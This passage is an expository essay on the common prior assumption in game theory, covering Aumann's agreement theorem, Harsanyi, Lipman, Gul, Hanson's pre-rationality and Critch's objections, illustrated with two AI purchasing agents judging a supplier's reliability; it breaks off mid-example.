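# Cooperation and bargaining among AI systems that do not share a common prior

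## What a prior is and what it means to share one

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes given evidence into account. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Two agents with the same prior can still disagree when one has seen evidence the other hasn't, while agents with different priors can disagree even after seeing the same evidence.

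Economic theory mostly leaves that last possibility out. It assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone's beliefs come from updating the same probability distribution. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, finds the assumption in virtually all of game theory and information economics. It is not an obvious assumption for AI systems, because different developers build them using different data and training methods, and nothing in that process guarantees that they start from the same probabilities. These systems increasingly deal with one another on behalf of different principals (the people, companies or states they act for). If their priors differ, it is unclear which standard results about agreement, trade and bargaining still apply to them.

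### One supplier, two buyers

Suppose two AI purchasing agents, A and B, buy parts for different companies, and both need to judge whether a certain supplier is reliable. A starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is, and B starts with 0.1. Both then read the same clean audit report. They agree that 40% of reliable suppliers get a clean report and 10% of unreliable ones do, so a clean report is four times as likely if the supplier is reliable.

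A state is a complete description of everything that matters to the problem, for instance "the supplier is reliable and the report is clean". An event is a set of states, so "the supplier is reliable" is an event containing two states, one with a clean report and one without. A prior spreads a total probability of 1 over the states, and here the two agents spread it very differently:

| State | A's prior | B's prior |
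|---|---|---|
| Reliable, clean report | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reliable, no clean report | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Unreliable, clean report | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Unreliable, no clean report | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Bayes' rule says how to get from these numbers to a posterior, the probabilities an agent holds after updating on its evidence. The agent drops every state that the evidence rules out and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

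P(reliable, given a clean report) = P(reliable and clean report) / P(clean report)

For A this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. For B it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A starts at odds of 1 to 1 that the supplier is reliable, and B starts at 1 to 9. Only the ratio of 40% to 10% matters, so the clean report multiplies both agents' odds by four, giving 4 to 1 and 4 to 9. A's odds were nine times B's before the report and still are afterwards. Evidence that both agents see and interpret in the same way changes each agent's odds but not the ratio between them.

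Both agents have the same evidence, agree on how strong it is, and have done the arithmetic correctly. But A still thinks the supplier is probably reliable, while B thinks it probably isn't.

### Who knows what

In the example both agents read the report, but usually some agents see things that others don't. Game theorists describe this by giving each agent an information partition, which groups the states into cells, each made up of states the agent cannot tell apart. If only A reads the report, A's partition has two cells, one for the clean-report states and one for the others, while B's has a single cell containing all four states. An agent's posterior at any state is its prior conditioned on the cell containing that state.

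The claim that an agent has some prior is very weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that, with finitely many states, one can always find a prior for each agent that generates its posteriors, though this may have to be a different prior for each agent. The common prior assumption is stronger because it requires a single prior to generate every agent's posteriors.

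Agents also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. What A should offer the supplier may depend on what B thinks, including what B thinks A thinks, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi encountered this regress when he tried to analyse games whose players don't know each other's payoffs. One of his examples is two competing firms, each ignorant of the other's costs and finances and unsure how much the other knows about its own. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) avoids the regress by combining all of a player's private information, including its beliefs about the other players, into one object called its type. For example, one possible type of B is "has read the clean report and gives a 70% chance that A has read it too".

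Harsanyi then supposed that a lottery assigns the types before play begins. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. This turns a game with an endless series of expectations about expectations into one that ordinary methods can handle. The known odds are a common prior, which Harsanyi knew was an extra assumption. He called the players' beliefs "consistent" when a single basic distribution lies behind them. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) distinguishes consistent games from inconsistent ones, like the game between A and B, for which no such distribution exists.

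The lottery's odds must be common knowledge, which requires more than each player knowing them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. This is mutual knowledge. Once a student says it out loud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is then common knowledge in the sense of Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Different priors can be common knowledge too. A and B could announce their priors of 0.5 and 0.1 to each other before the report arrives, and neither would have to change their prior.

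Under Lipman's definition, agents have a common prior if one probability distribution over the states gives every cell of every agent's partition a probability above zero, and each agent's beliefs in each cell follow from it by conditioning. If A and B both used A's column of the table and only A had read the report, they would have a common prior, even though A would now give the supplier an 80% chance of being reliable and B would still give it 50%. They can't have one with the two different columns, because a single distribution would have to give the supplier both a 50% and a 10% chance of being reliable before anyone reads anything.

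An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. Whether an arrangement is Pareto-optimal can depend on when the parties judge it, as Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) stress in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*. Two companies may both gain from insuring each other's warehouses against a flood, but once one of them learns that its own warehouse will stay dry, it has no reason to sign. Ex ante Pareto optimality judges the arrangement before the parties have made any of the relevant observations. For example, the rule "order jointly if the report is clean, otherwise don't" is ex ante Pareto-optimal for two companies when no other rule would raise one company's expected payoff without lowering the other's. With a common prior, both companies use the same probabilities to calculate those expected payoffs. Without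 one, the usual convention is that each party uses its own probabilities, which can affect which rules count as ex ante Pareto-optimal.

### Information, priors and values

Suppose A wants to place the order and B refuses. The disagreement could have at least three causes, which call for different responses.

B may simply not have seen the report. If both agents began at 0.50 and only A has read it, A is now at 0.80 and B is still at 0.50. If A forwards the report and B updates on it, both will be at 0.80, because the same prior and the same evidence give the same posterior. For this to work, B must believe that the report is genuine, and A must be willing to share it, which A may not be if it hopes to profit from knowing more.

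Or the agents may have different priors, as in the original example. A then has no more evidence to send. It can tell B that it started from 0.5, but B would take that as a fact about A, not about the supplier. (The two might even want to bet on the supplier, each expecting to win.) Talking can still help, partly because what counts as a prior depends on which evidence one has set aside. If B's 0.1 came from a file of late deliveries by similar firms, it is the posterior from an earlier round of updating, and B can send A the file. B might also suspect that A's 0.5 reflects some experience A can no longer spell out, and shift toward it for that reason. New evidence may help too, even though the ratio of their odds stays the same. A second, independent clean report would take A to 0.94 and B to 0.64, so both would now think the supplier probably reliable. None of this is guaranteed to work,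 and if two agents have pooled everything they know and still disagree, applying Bayes' rule does not bring them any closer.

The remaining possibility is that A and B agree about the supplier but want different things. Suppose both put the probability that the supplier delivers at 0.80, and a successful order earns either company 1. If the supplier fails, A's company loses 1, but B's loses 10 because its factory stops. A expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from ordering, while B expects to lose 1.2 (0.8 − 2 = −1.2) and declines. More facts of the kind they already share won't settle this, but a contract that compensates B's company for late parts might.

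An observer who sees only that B refuses can't tell whether B is pessimistic or cautious. If B has the posterior of 0.31 and a loss of only 1, it again expects to lose by ordering, this time about 0.38, and again declines.

Economists have treated utilities and probabilities very differently. They take it for granted that people have different utilities (a utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome) and don't ask anyone to justify them. Yet in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, each decision maker has its own probabilities as well as its own utilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are. One natural reply is that probabilities are about the world, so they can be right or wrong. Much of the dispute over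 the common prior assumption is about whether this reply is good enough.

Differences in priors are also surprisingly hard to tell apart from differences in information when all we know is what the agents believe. Lipman starts with two agents who have no private information and hold priors of 2/3 and 1/3 on some event, which here could be that the supplier is reliable. He then builds a model with a common prior that gives the same two numbers. The simplest version has four equally likely states, "reliable 1", "reliable 2", "unreliable 1" and "unreliable 2". The first agent can identify "unreliable 2" but can't tell the other three apart. The second can identify "reliable 2" but can't tell the remaining three apart. If the true state is "reliable 1", the first agent assigns probability 2/3 to the supplier being reliable, because the supplier is reliable in two of the three states that agent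 can't tell apart. The second assigns 1/3, because the supplier is reliable in only one of its three.

The copy differs from the original story at the next level of beliefs. In the original, each agent is certain of the other's probability. In the copy, the first agent gives a 1/3 chance to "reliable 2", where the second agent would be certain that the supplier is reliable. Adding more copies of the states moves this discrepancy to a higher level, and Lipman proves that it can be moved as high as one likes, as long as the agents' original priors rule out the same states. Only the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs settles whether the agents have a common prior. So if A and B tell each other their probabilities and their guesses about each other's probabilities, and stop after any fixed number of rounds, what they have said is compatible with their having a common prior and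 having seen different evidence. To do better, they have to share the evidence itself.

### Where this leaves AI systems

A language model's starting probabilities, so far as it has any, come from its training data and how its developer trained it, not from a list of priors the developer wrote down. If two developers make different choices, there is no particular reason to expect their models to start with the same probabilities, though the probabilities might be close, for instance because the training data overlap. It takes experiments to find out how far current models have stable probabilities to compare.

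Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), who work on systems of many interacting agents, write in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* that agents in most real-world environments do not have the same prior information. They add that an agent's beliefs are private, so others have to infer them from its actions. They favour explicitly modelling the stage at which agents form their initial beliefs, and letting each agent have its own. They knew of no convincing attempt to do this in practice, and criticism of the common prior had so far been mainly philosophical and theoretical.

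## Whether rational agents must share a prior

Everyone in this debate accepts that rational agents can hold different probabilities when they have different information. They disagree about whether rational agents can differ when they have the same information. If not, at least one of the two purchasing agents in the supplier example was irrational before it saw any evidence, since A started at 0.5 and B at 0.1.

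Harsanyi leaned towards thinking that they can't. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* he advised analysts to look for one distribution behind all the players' beliefs unless they had a special reason not to, though he also extended his theory to games without one. In 1976 Aumann credited him with a blunter claim, the "Harsanyi doctrine": people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Spelled out, the argument for a common prior runs roughly like this:

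1. For any body of information, there is exactly one set of probabilities that it is rational to hold.
2. Before they receive any information, two agents have the same information, namely none.
3. So two rational agents start with the same probabilities.
4. Rational agents change their probabilities only by applying Bayes' rule to new information.
5. So everything they believe later comes from one prior.

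An opponent of the common prior assumption can deny that agents with the same information must assign the same probabilities, since Savage's theory allows them to differ. The economist Faruk Gul instead doubted that it is meaningful to talk about a time before agents have any information, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch denies that real agents change their beliefs only through Bayes' rule.

### Does information settle the probabilities?

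Savage's axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another. For example, the probability an agent gives an event shouldn't depend on the prize it would win if the event happened. A can meet every such requirement with a prior of 0.5, and so can B with a prior of 0.1. Aumann (1987) admits in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that the common prior is the only part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach.

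Aumann speculated that Savage might have welcomed the common prior assumption. As far as Aumann knew, Savage never dealt formally with more than one decision maker, and he wrote that he would welcome any criteria of reasonable judgment he had overlooked. On this account, Savage called probabilities personal because he knew of no further criteria, though he hadn't ruled out finding more.

Morris asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Aumann had already asked this in his article, in almost the same words, and answered it. He thought that tastes are personal by nature, so it would be silly to talk about unbiased ones, while people do try to make unbiased probability estimates and criticise each other for wishful thinking. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one's tastes should be. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*,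 Robin Hanson makes the related point that calling an event unlikely means something different from caring less about what happens if it occurs.

All this seems right, but it shows only that some probabilities are better than others, not that the available information determines a single best one. Two experts can study the same file and give different estimates, in which case the advice to consult an expert is not much help.

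According to Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016), Harsanyi held that rationality can fix a unique set of probabilities, and he proposed criteria for finding it, such as simplicity and the principle of indifference. That principle gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its well-known weakness is that the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, so two agents could both follow it and still start with different priors. For example, the supplier has a 1/2 probability of being reliable if the possibilities are "reliable" and "unreliable", but 1/3 if they are "reliable", "slow" and "fraudulent".

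Hédoin adds that Harsanyi's criteria can mislead agents that have to predict each other. Whether B places an order depends on what B believes, so A's best estimate of B's behaviour depends on how B picked its prior. If B doesn't follow the criteria, A will predict B badly by assuming that it does. Criteria for rational priors are therefore safe to use in predicting other agents only if one already expects those agents to follow them.

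Ordinary disagreement between people looks like evidence against the doctrine that rational agents must share a prior. Aumann conceded in 1976 that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. His reply leaves the doctrine intact as an ideal but makes it a poor guide to any agent that might be biased.

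### Shared experience and tidy models

Agents may end up with a common prior even though rationality doesn't require it. Savage pointed out that, after enough observations, all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions. That claim is about posteriors in the long run, and it holds only under certain conditions. A bolder argument defines "information" broadly, as Aumann does when he allows it to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. By the same reasoning, an AI system's whole training could count as information, and two systems with quite different training could still have a common prior.

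But information can only update an agent that already has a prior. Nobody holds beliefs before having genes, and a neural network with random initial weights encodes no beliefs about suppliers for the training data to revise. One can imagine an agent that did have beliefs at that stage and ask what it should have believed, but the common prior is then an assumption about this imaginary agent, and the actual history of A and B doesn't support it.

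A more modest proposal is that common priors come from a common culture, a view Hédoin quotes from the economist Herbert Gintis. In Hédoin's model, people share a prior only about events inside a community they all know they belong to, and can differ about everything else. Hédoin doubts that merely knowing one belongs to a community could produce such exact agreement. The proposal also makes the common prior a fact about certain groups, so one would have to check for it in each case. Two language models trained on overlapping text might have similar priors for this sort of reason, but most of the theorems require identical ones.

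Economists also have a practical reason to assume a common prior, which is that models without one can allow almost anything. Aumann's 1987 article has a striking example. Two players each choose a move without seeing the other's, and the column player then pays the row player the amount shown (a negative number means that the row player pays):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
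| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee winning at least 1 by playing Top, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than 1 by playing Left. If they share a prior and it is common knowledge that both are rational, they play Top and Left.

Now suppose their priors differ. When the row player picks Middle, it gives Centre a probability of 2/3 and Right 1/3, and when it picks Bottom, it gives Right 2/3 and Centre 1/3. Either way it expects to win (2/3 × 9) − (1/3 × 9) = 3, which is more than the 2 it would expect from Top. When the column player picks Centre, it gives Bottom a probability of 2/3, and when it picks Right, it gives Middle 2/3, so it also expects to win 3, compared with 2 from Left. Although one player's gain is always the other's loss, each thinks it can outguess the other, so neither wants to change its move.

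Aumann thought that different priors hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study. He also noted that in a broad class of two-player games, a modeller can choose priors so that each player expects nearly its highest possible payoff. Hellman quotes Samuelson's similar complaint that different priors let a modeller generate virtually any outcome.

According to Hédoin, Morris's survey found that most justifications for the common prior are pragmatic ones of this kind. But economists accept a free choice of utilities, which also lets a modeller explain a great deal. Models without a common prior may also still rule some outcomes out. *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, Hellman's 2012 thesis, defines a distance between a set of beliefs and the nearest case with a common prior, and proves that this distance limits how much the agents can disagree once their disagreement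 is common knowledge. The distance can only shrink as the agents learn more. If it is small for two agents, the standard results about disagreement are nearly right for them.

Economists may assume a common prior to keep their models simple, but that doesn't give us reason to expect A and B to have one. Someone who has to make these two systems work together can't choose their priors to get a sharper theorem.

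### Was there ever a prior stage?

Gul makes a more basic criticism by questioning what the common prior assumption means. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), he distinguishes two ways to read the models. On the first, the agents really did hold their priors at an earlier time, before each learned something different. The priors are then real beliefs, but being Bayesian doesn't make them equal. On the second, the model describes only what the agents believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs and so on, and every state except the actual one is a device for writing those beliefs down. There was then no earlier stage, and it is hard to say what someone accepts by accepting a common prior over imaginary states.

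In one of Gul's examples, one person knows whether it is raining and a second does not. The second gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and the first considers these equally likely. This setup is common knowledge. There are four states, one for each combination of the weather and the second person's probability.

No common prior fits these beliefs. The first person thinks the second person's probability of rain is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5, whether or not it rains. Under a common prior, that number would therefore carry no information about the weather, and rain would have to be equally likely in both cases. But the second person gives rain a probability of 0.4 in one case and 0.5 in the other. If nobody ever held a prior before forming these beliefs, what have the two people done wrong?

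Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, found an answer that mentions only present beliefs. They give each state a number, which one could think of as the value of some asset:

| State | Value |
|---|---|
| Rain, second person at 0.4 | 0 |
| Rain, second person at 0.5 | 0.22 |
| No rain, second person at 0.4 | 0.20 |
| No rain, second person at 0.5 | 0.02 |

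The first person always expects a value of 0.11. If it is raining, this is the average of 0 and 0.22, and if it isn't, the average of 0.20 and 0.02. The second person always expects 0.12, either as 0.6 × 0.20 or as the average of 0.22 and 0.02. Since these expectations are the same in every state, they are common knowledge. The two people openly disagree about what the asset is worth on average. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, for two agents, having a common prior (in a weak sense that they define) amounts to having no open disagreement of this sort about anything. (The same idea can be put in terms of bets.)

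In a different reply, also from 1998 and recounted by Hédoin, Aumann argued that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as the situations in axiomatic arguments often are. He then proved that agents must have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and have the same probabilities whenever they have the same information. Hédoin objects that the second of these conditions is already the common prior assumption in other words. Aumann also wrote that he knew of no evidence or argument for agents whose different priors are common knowledge. Hédoin offers betting on sports as a likely example.

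Both replies address Gul's worry about meaning, but I think Bonanno and Nehring's is more convincing because one can check it against agents' actual beliefs.

Neither reply gives B a reason to give up its 0.1, because each explains at most what a common prior would amount to, not why two agents should have one.

### What the agents' beliefs can reveal

Even if a common prior is a matter of present beliefs, Lipman's result about copied states limits how well we can test for one by asking A and B what they believe. Any finite list of answers will fit a common prior as long as the agents' priors rule out the same states. A longer list only requires more copies. In his example, matching N levels of belief, with beliefs about the supplier as the first level, takes 2 to the power N copies of each original state, so ten levels take 1,024 copies.

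A finite list of questions can expose only a disagreement about what is possible. For example, if A is certain that the supplier is reliable and also certain that B assigns this probability zero, A's beliefs cannot come from a common prior.

However, Lipman's copies match the original only in what the agents believe at the actual state, and differ in what would have happened otherwise. In the original example, the first agent has no private information, so it always gives the supplier a 2/3 chance of being reliable. In the copy, however large, there is a 1/4 chance that the first agent is certain the supplier is unreliable. A developer who could run the agent many times, with fresh private information each time, might notice this difference, but someone who heard its opinion only once could not.

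A result in Hellman's thesis, proved with Dov Samet, shows that how much agents' beliefs reveal about their priors also depends on which states each agent can tell apart. Suppose there are four states. A can't tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4, and B can't tell state 2 from state 3 but recognises the other two. If each agent gives positive probability to every state it can't rule out, a common prior always exists. A's beliefs fix the ratio between the probabilities of states 1 and 2 and the ratio between those of 3 and 4, B's fix the ratio between those of 2 and 3, and some four probabilities always have those ratios. Even a complete account of the agents' beliefs therefore can't show that they started from different priors. Now suppose B can't tell state 1 from state 2 either. B's beliefs then also fix the ratio for states 1 and 2, and there is no common prior unless that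 ratio happens to equal A's, so almost any pair of beliefs shows that the agents started from different priors.

### Where a prior comes from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what an agent can consistently believe about how it got its prior, without assuming that rational agents with the same information must agree. This question can't arise in standard models because every agent in them knows everyone's prior. Hanson therefore adds possibilities in which the agents received different priors from the ones they have.

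He then imagines a "pre-agent" for each agent, which doesn't yet know which priors the agents will get. Its probabilities are the agent's pre-prior. They cover ordinary matters, such as whether the supplier is reliable, and also the process that hands out priors. Different agents may have different pre-priors. Hanson's one substantive requirement, which he calls pre-rationality, connects an agent's pre-prior to its own prior. For A it is

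q(E, given the priors everyone received) = p(E)

where q is A's pre-prior, p is the prior A received, and E is any ordinary event. In other words, A's prior should be what its pre-agent would have believed on learning how the priors turned out.

Suppose A and B could have received each other's priors. Pre-rationality then requires these probabilities that the supplier is reliable:

| | A received 0.5, B received 0.1 | A received 0.1, B received 0.5 |
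|---|---|---|
| A's pre-prior | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B's pre-prior | 0.1 | 0.5 |

According to A's pre-prior, the supplier is five times as likely to be reliable in the cases where A received the higher prior. Each agent must also believe that, given its own prior, the other's prior provides no further information about the supplier. So each must think that the process that produced its own prior tracked the truth, and that the other's process did so only to the extent that the two priors were correlated.

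But if A thinks the swap had nothing to do with the supplier, the two numbers in its row must be equal, which means the priors were the same. Pre-rational agents with different priors must therefore disagree about where those priors came from. Hanson's example is a sister and brother who differ in optimism because of their genes. Under Mendel's rules, neither was more likely to inherit optimism in a world where it was warranted, so neither can reasonably let that genetic difference affect their prior.

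People know little about the origins of their own priors, but developers could in principle document an AI system's training in detail. Suppose A and B come from the same code and data and, according to the records, differ only because a random seed put the data in a different order. Neither has any reason to think the seed was related to the supplier. If both are pre-rational, they can't keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, although Hanson's condition doesn't determine which number they should adopt instead. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives a similar example, in which a drunk programmer set the parameter that makes an AI system optimistic or pessimistic.

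If the records show instead that A trained on ten years of supplier audits that B never saw, at least part of the difference is information, and A's developer could give B the audits. A difference in method is harder to resolve. For example, A's developer might have removed promotional articles from the training data while B's developer kept them. Both systems can read both records and agree on what happened in training, but still disagree about which choice made the results more accurate. That is a real dispute about the origins of their priors, so under Hanson's theorem they can keep different priors.

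One can also ask why an agent should be pre-rational at all. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the condition as treating the details of one's own creation like an update. But no actual agent ever held the pre-prior, and Bayes' rule only governs changes between beliefs that an agent holds. Gul's question about the missing prior stage therefore applies to the pre-prior too. Hanson answers a narrower version of this objection, that an agent learns about its genes or training only later in life. He lets the pre-agent take that background knowledge as given, and the results still hold. B could still reply that it has to start reasoning from somewhere, and that it judges the records of its own training using the prior in question. This reply is weakest when the priors differ because of something plainly irrelevant, such as a random seed.

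### Agents that change their minds by thinking

Critch, who works on AI systems that several people control together, called common priors "extremely unrealistic" in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. He said that if a theorem needs a score of 1 on some measure of agreement, the real-world score would be something like 0.3. A person's prior might be in their DNA or something they were born with, he argued, but on any sensible account it dates from before they had met many other people. Since people differ in genes and culture, he sees no reason to expect their priors to match.

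He also doubted that people often have common knowledge of what they disagree about. Two people might trace their disagreement about privacy from AI systems to a prediction about whether losing it will distress people, then stop without checking that they mean the same thing by distress. In his experience, talking longer always turns up some confusion or difference in information that neither had noticed.

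His most basic objection is that no physical agent is Bayesian, because being one would take infinite computation. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, so only new observations can change its mind, whereas real agents can also change their minds by thinking. For example, an agent might reasonably start with a probability of 0.25 that 1,000,001 is prime, because about one in four numbers of that size that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 are prime. When it finds that 101 × 9,901 = 1,000,001, it drops the probability to zero without having observed anything new. An ideal Bayesian would have started at zero.

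It isn't obvious what counts as such an agent's prior. Filan suggested that it could be the agent's current way of forming beliefs from everything it has seen, and that this might change when the agent learns a new rule of inference. People from different cultures could then reason their way to closer priors by means other than Bayesian updating. Critch accepted that people revise their priors this way, but described it as becoming a different Bayesian agent, since a Bayesian agent could not revise its own prior like this.

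On either description, A and B could have the same evidence, starting probabilities and goals, and still disagree because A has worked through the supplier's accounts and B has only skimmed them. To an observer, this would look like a difference in priors, but A could resolve it by sending B the calculation, which B can check for itself.

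## What the agreement theorem requires

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives an event probability a and the other gives it probability b, then a = b. This holds even if the agents have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw. They can disagree only if their probabilities are not common knowledge. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once common knowledge is precisely defined.

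Common knowledge is a strong requirement, as a small example shows. A supplier ships a part from one of four depots, each equally likely. Parts from depots 1 and 4 arrive on time, and parts from depots 2 and 3 arrive late. Agent A knows whether the part comes from the north (depots 1 and 2) or the south (depots 3 and 4). Agent B knows only whether it comes from depot 4. The part actually comes from depot 1.

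A has narrowed the depot down to 1 or 2, so it gives a probability of 1/2 that the part will be on time. B has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3, so it gives 1/3. Each also knows the other's probability. B knows A's because A would also give 1/2 if the depot were in the south, and A knows B's because B would give 1/3 whether the depot is 1 or 2.

They have a common prior, know each other's posteriors, and still disagree. The theorem doesn't apply because the posteriors aren't common knowledge. As far as B knows, the depot could be 3. If it were, A would think it might be 4, and at depot 4 B would be certain that the part will arrive on time. So B can't be sure that A knows B's number. (The depots are only dressing. The numbers are from Aumann's article.)

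### The proof with one prior, and with two

The smallest event that is common knowledge, M, consists of the true state, every state that either agent can't tell apart from it, every state that either agent can't tell apart from those, and so on until there are no more states to add. In the depot example, M contains all four depots.

M never cuts through one of an agent's cells, so it consists of whole cells of A's partition and also of whole cells of B's. The proof then takes four steps, where E is the event the agents are discussing:

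1. It is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a, so A's posterior is a in every one of A's cells inside M.
2. P(E | M) is the average of P(E | cell) over those cells, weighted by how likely each cell is given M. Every number in the average is a, so P(E | M) = a.
3. The same reasoning about B's cells gives P(E | M) = b.
4. P(E | M) is a single number, so a = b.

If the agents have different priors, P_A and P_B, the first step still works, but the second gives P_A(E | M) = a and the third gives P_B(E | M) = b. These two probabilities can differ, so the proof no longer shows that a = b. For the two purchasing agents, M is the event that the audit report is clean, and a and b are their posteriors of 0.80 and about 0.31.

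Even without a common prior, averaging over the cells removes each agent's private evidence, so a and b are what the two agents would believe if they knew only M. If the rest of the proof holds, an open disagreement is therefore a disagreement between priors, however different the agents' evidence.

The common prior also has to cover much more than E. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with the same uniform prior over how biased a coin is. One sees three heads and a tail, and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of landing heads. The other sees one head and three tails, and gives it a 1/3 chance. Someone who had seen only a single toss land heads would also say 2/3, so how far each person should revise their estimate depends on how many tosses they think the other saw. The theorem requires a common prior over that too. Two AI systems would need to start with the same probabilities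 for what each of them might have read, as well as for whether the supplier is reliable.

### Agreeing by exchanging numbers

Agents can try to make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two agents with a common prior and finite partitions will reach the same posterior if they keep announcing and revising their posteriors. Each informative announcement rules out some states, and there are only finitely many. Once the announcements stop being informative, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

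With the four depots, the conversation goes like this:

1. A says 1/2. B learns nothing, because A would have said so in any case.
2. B says 1/3. At depot 4 it would have said 1, so A now knows that the depot isn't 4.
3. A says 1/2 again. This time the number is informative. If the part came from the south, A would now know that it came from depot 3 and would say 0. So B rules out depot 3.
4. B is left with depots 1 and 2, and says 1/2.

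A never changed its number, yet repeating it moved B from 1/3 to 1/2. For any n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting numbers for n − 1 steps and then agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite series of announcements could come from two Bayesian agents with a common prior, provided that once one agent announces 0 or 1, the other immediately agrees. In one of its examples, both agents say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. So, as with Lipman's copied states, a log of two AI systems announcing conflicting numbers doesn't show that their priors differ.

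The probability they agree on may not be the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. Suppose A has a bolt and B has a nut. Each is equally likely to be metric or imperial, independently of the other, and they fit only if they match. A looks at its bolt and gives a probability of 1/2 that they fit. B looks at its nut and also says 1/2. They agree immediately, and exchanging probabilities again would not change either one. If A had said which type of bolt it had, B would have known whether they fit.

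Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. For almost every prior, one step of the exchange brings the agents to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly. In the bolt example, if 60% of nuts are metric, A reports 0.6 when its bolt is metric and 0.4 when it is imperial, so the other agent can infer the bolt's type from the number. But this inference depends on exact reporting. If 50.1% of nuts are metric, A's two possible reports are 0.501 and 0.499, which both round to 0.50 at two decimal places.

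*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which two agents who agree are also accurate, meaning close to the answer they would reach by pooling their information. Roughly, the agents' pieces of information must be substitutes, so that learning what one agent knows makes the other's knowledge less valuable. Facts about a bolt and its matching nut are the opposite, since knowing about one is useless without knowing about the other.

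Agreement also does not guarantee that the agents are closer to the truth. In a survey of this literature, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) describe two scientists who both initially assign a probability of 75% to a false proposition. They run different experiments, then exchange probabilities until they agree on 78%.

### When common knowledge is only approximate

If a channel loses one message in a hundred, the sender can't be certain that a message arrived, so the message's content doesn't become common knowledge. The agreement theorem would be fragile if this small doubt were enough to make its conclusion fail.

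An agent p-believes an event if it gives the event a probability of at least p. An event E is common p-belief when some event C has occurred such that, whenever C occurs, every agent p-believes both C and E. For example, when a message gets through on a faulty line, the receiver is certain that it arrived. If the sender is 99% sure that it did, the message's contents are common 0.99-belief.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved a version of the theorem for this case in 1989, and Zvika Neeman later refined it. If agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) sets out the proof, which is again mostly averaging. Let C be the event that the posteriors a and b are common p-belief, and take all the cells in which A gives C a probability of at least p. A's posterior is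 a in each of these cells, so a is also the probability of E given their union.

C makes up at least a fraction p of that larger event. Write x for P(E | C). Then a is at least px, reached only if E never happens in the rest of the larger event, and at most px + (1 − p), reached only if E always happens there. The same limits apply to b, so a and b differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.95 and x = 0.6, for example, both lie between 0.57 and 0.62.

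### Knowing how the other agent reasons

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objects that the proof uses assumptions that Aumann's statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that both update by conditioning on it, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and that neither agent updates on anything false. Lederman shows that when these conditions hold but are not common knowledge, agents with a common prior can disagree openly.

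Here is a simple case of the kind he has in mind. A and B each read a different report on the supplier. Each report may be good or bad, and the four combinations are equally likely. The agents share a prior, which gives these probabilities that the supplier is reliable:

| | B's report is good | B's report is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A's report is good | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A's report is bad | 0.5 | 0.1 |

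A's report is good and B's is bad. Neither knows what the other read, so A averages 0.9 and 0.5 and says 0.7, while B averages 0.5 and 0.1 and says 0.3. Normally each could work out the other's report from the number the other gave, and both would move to 0.5.

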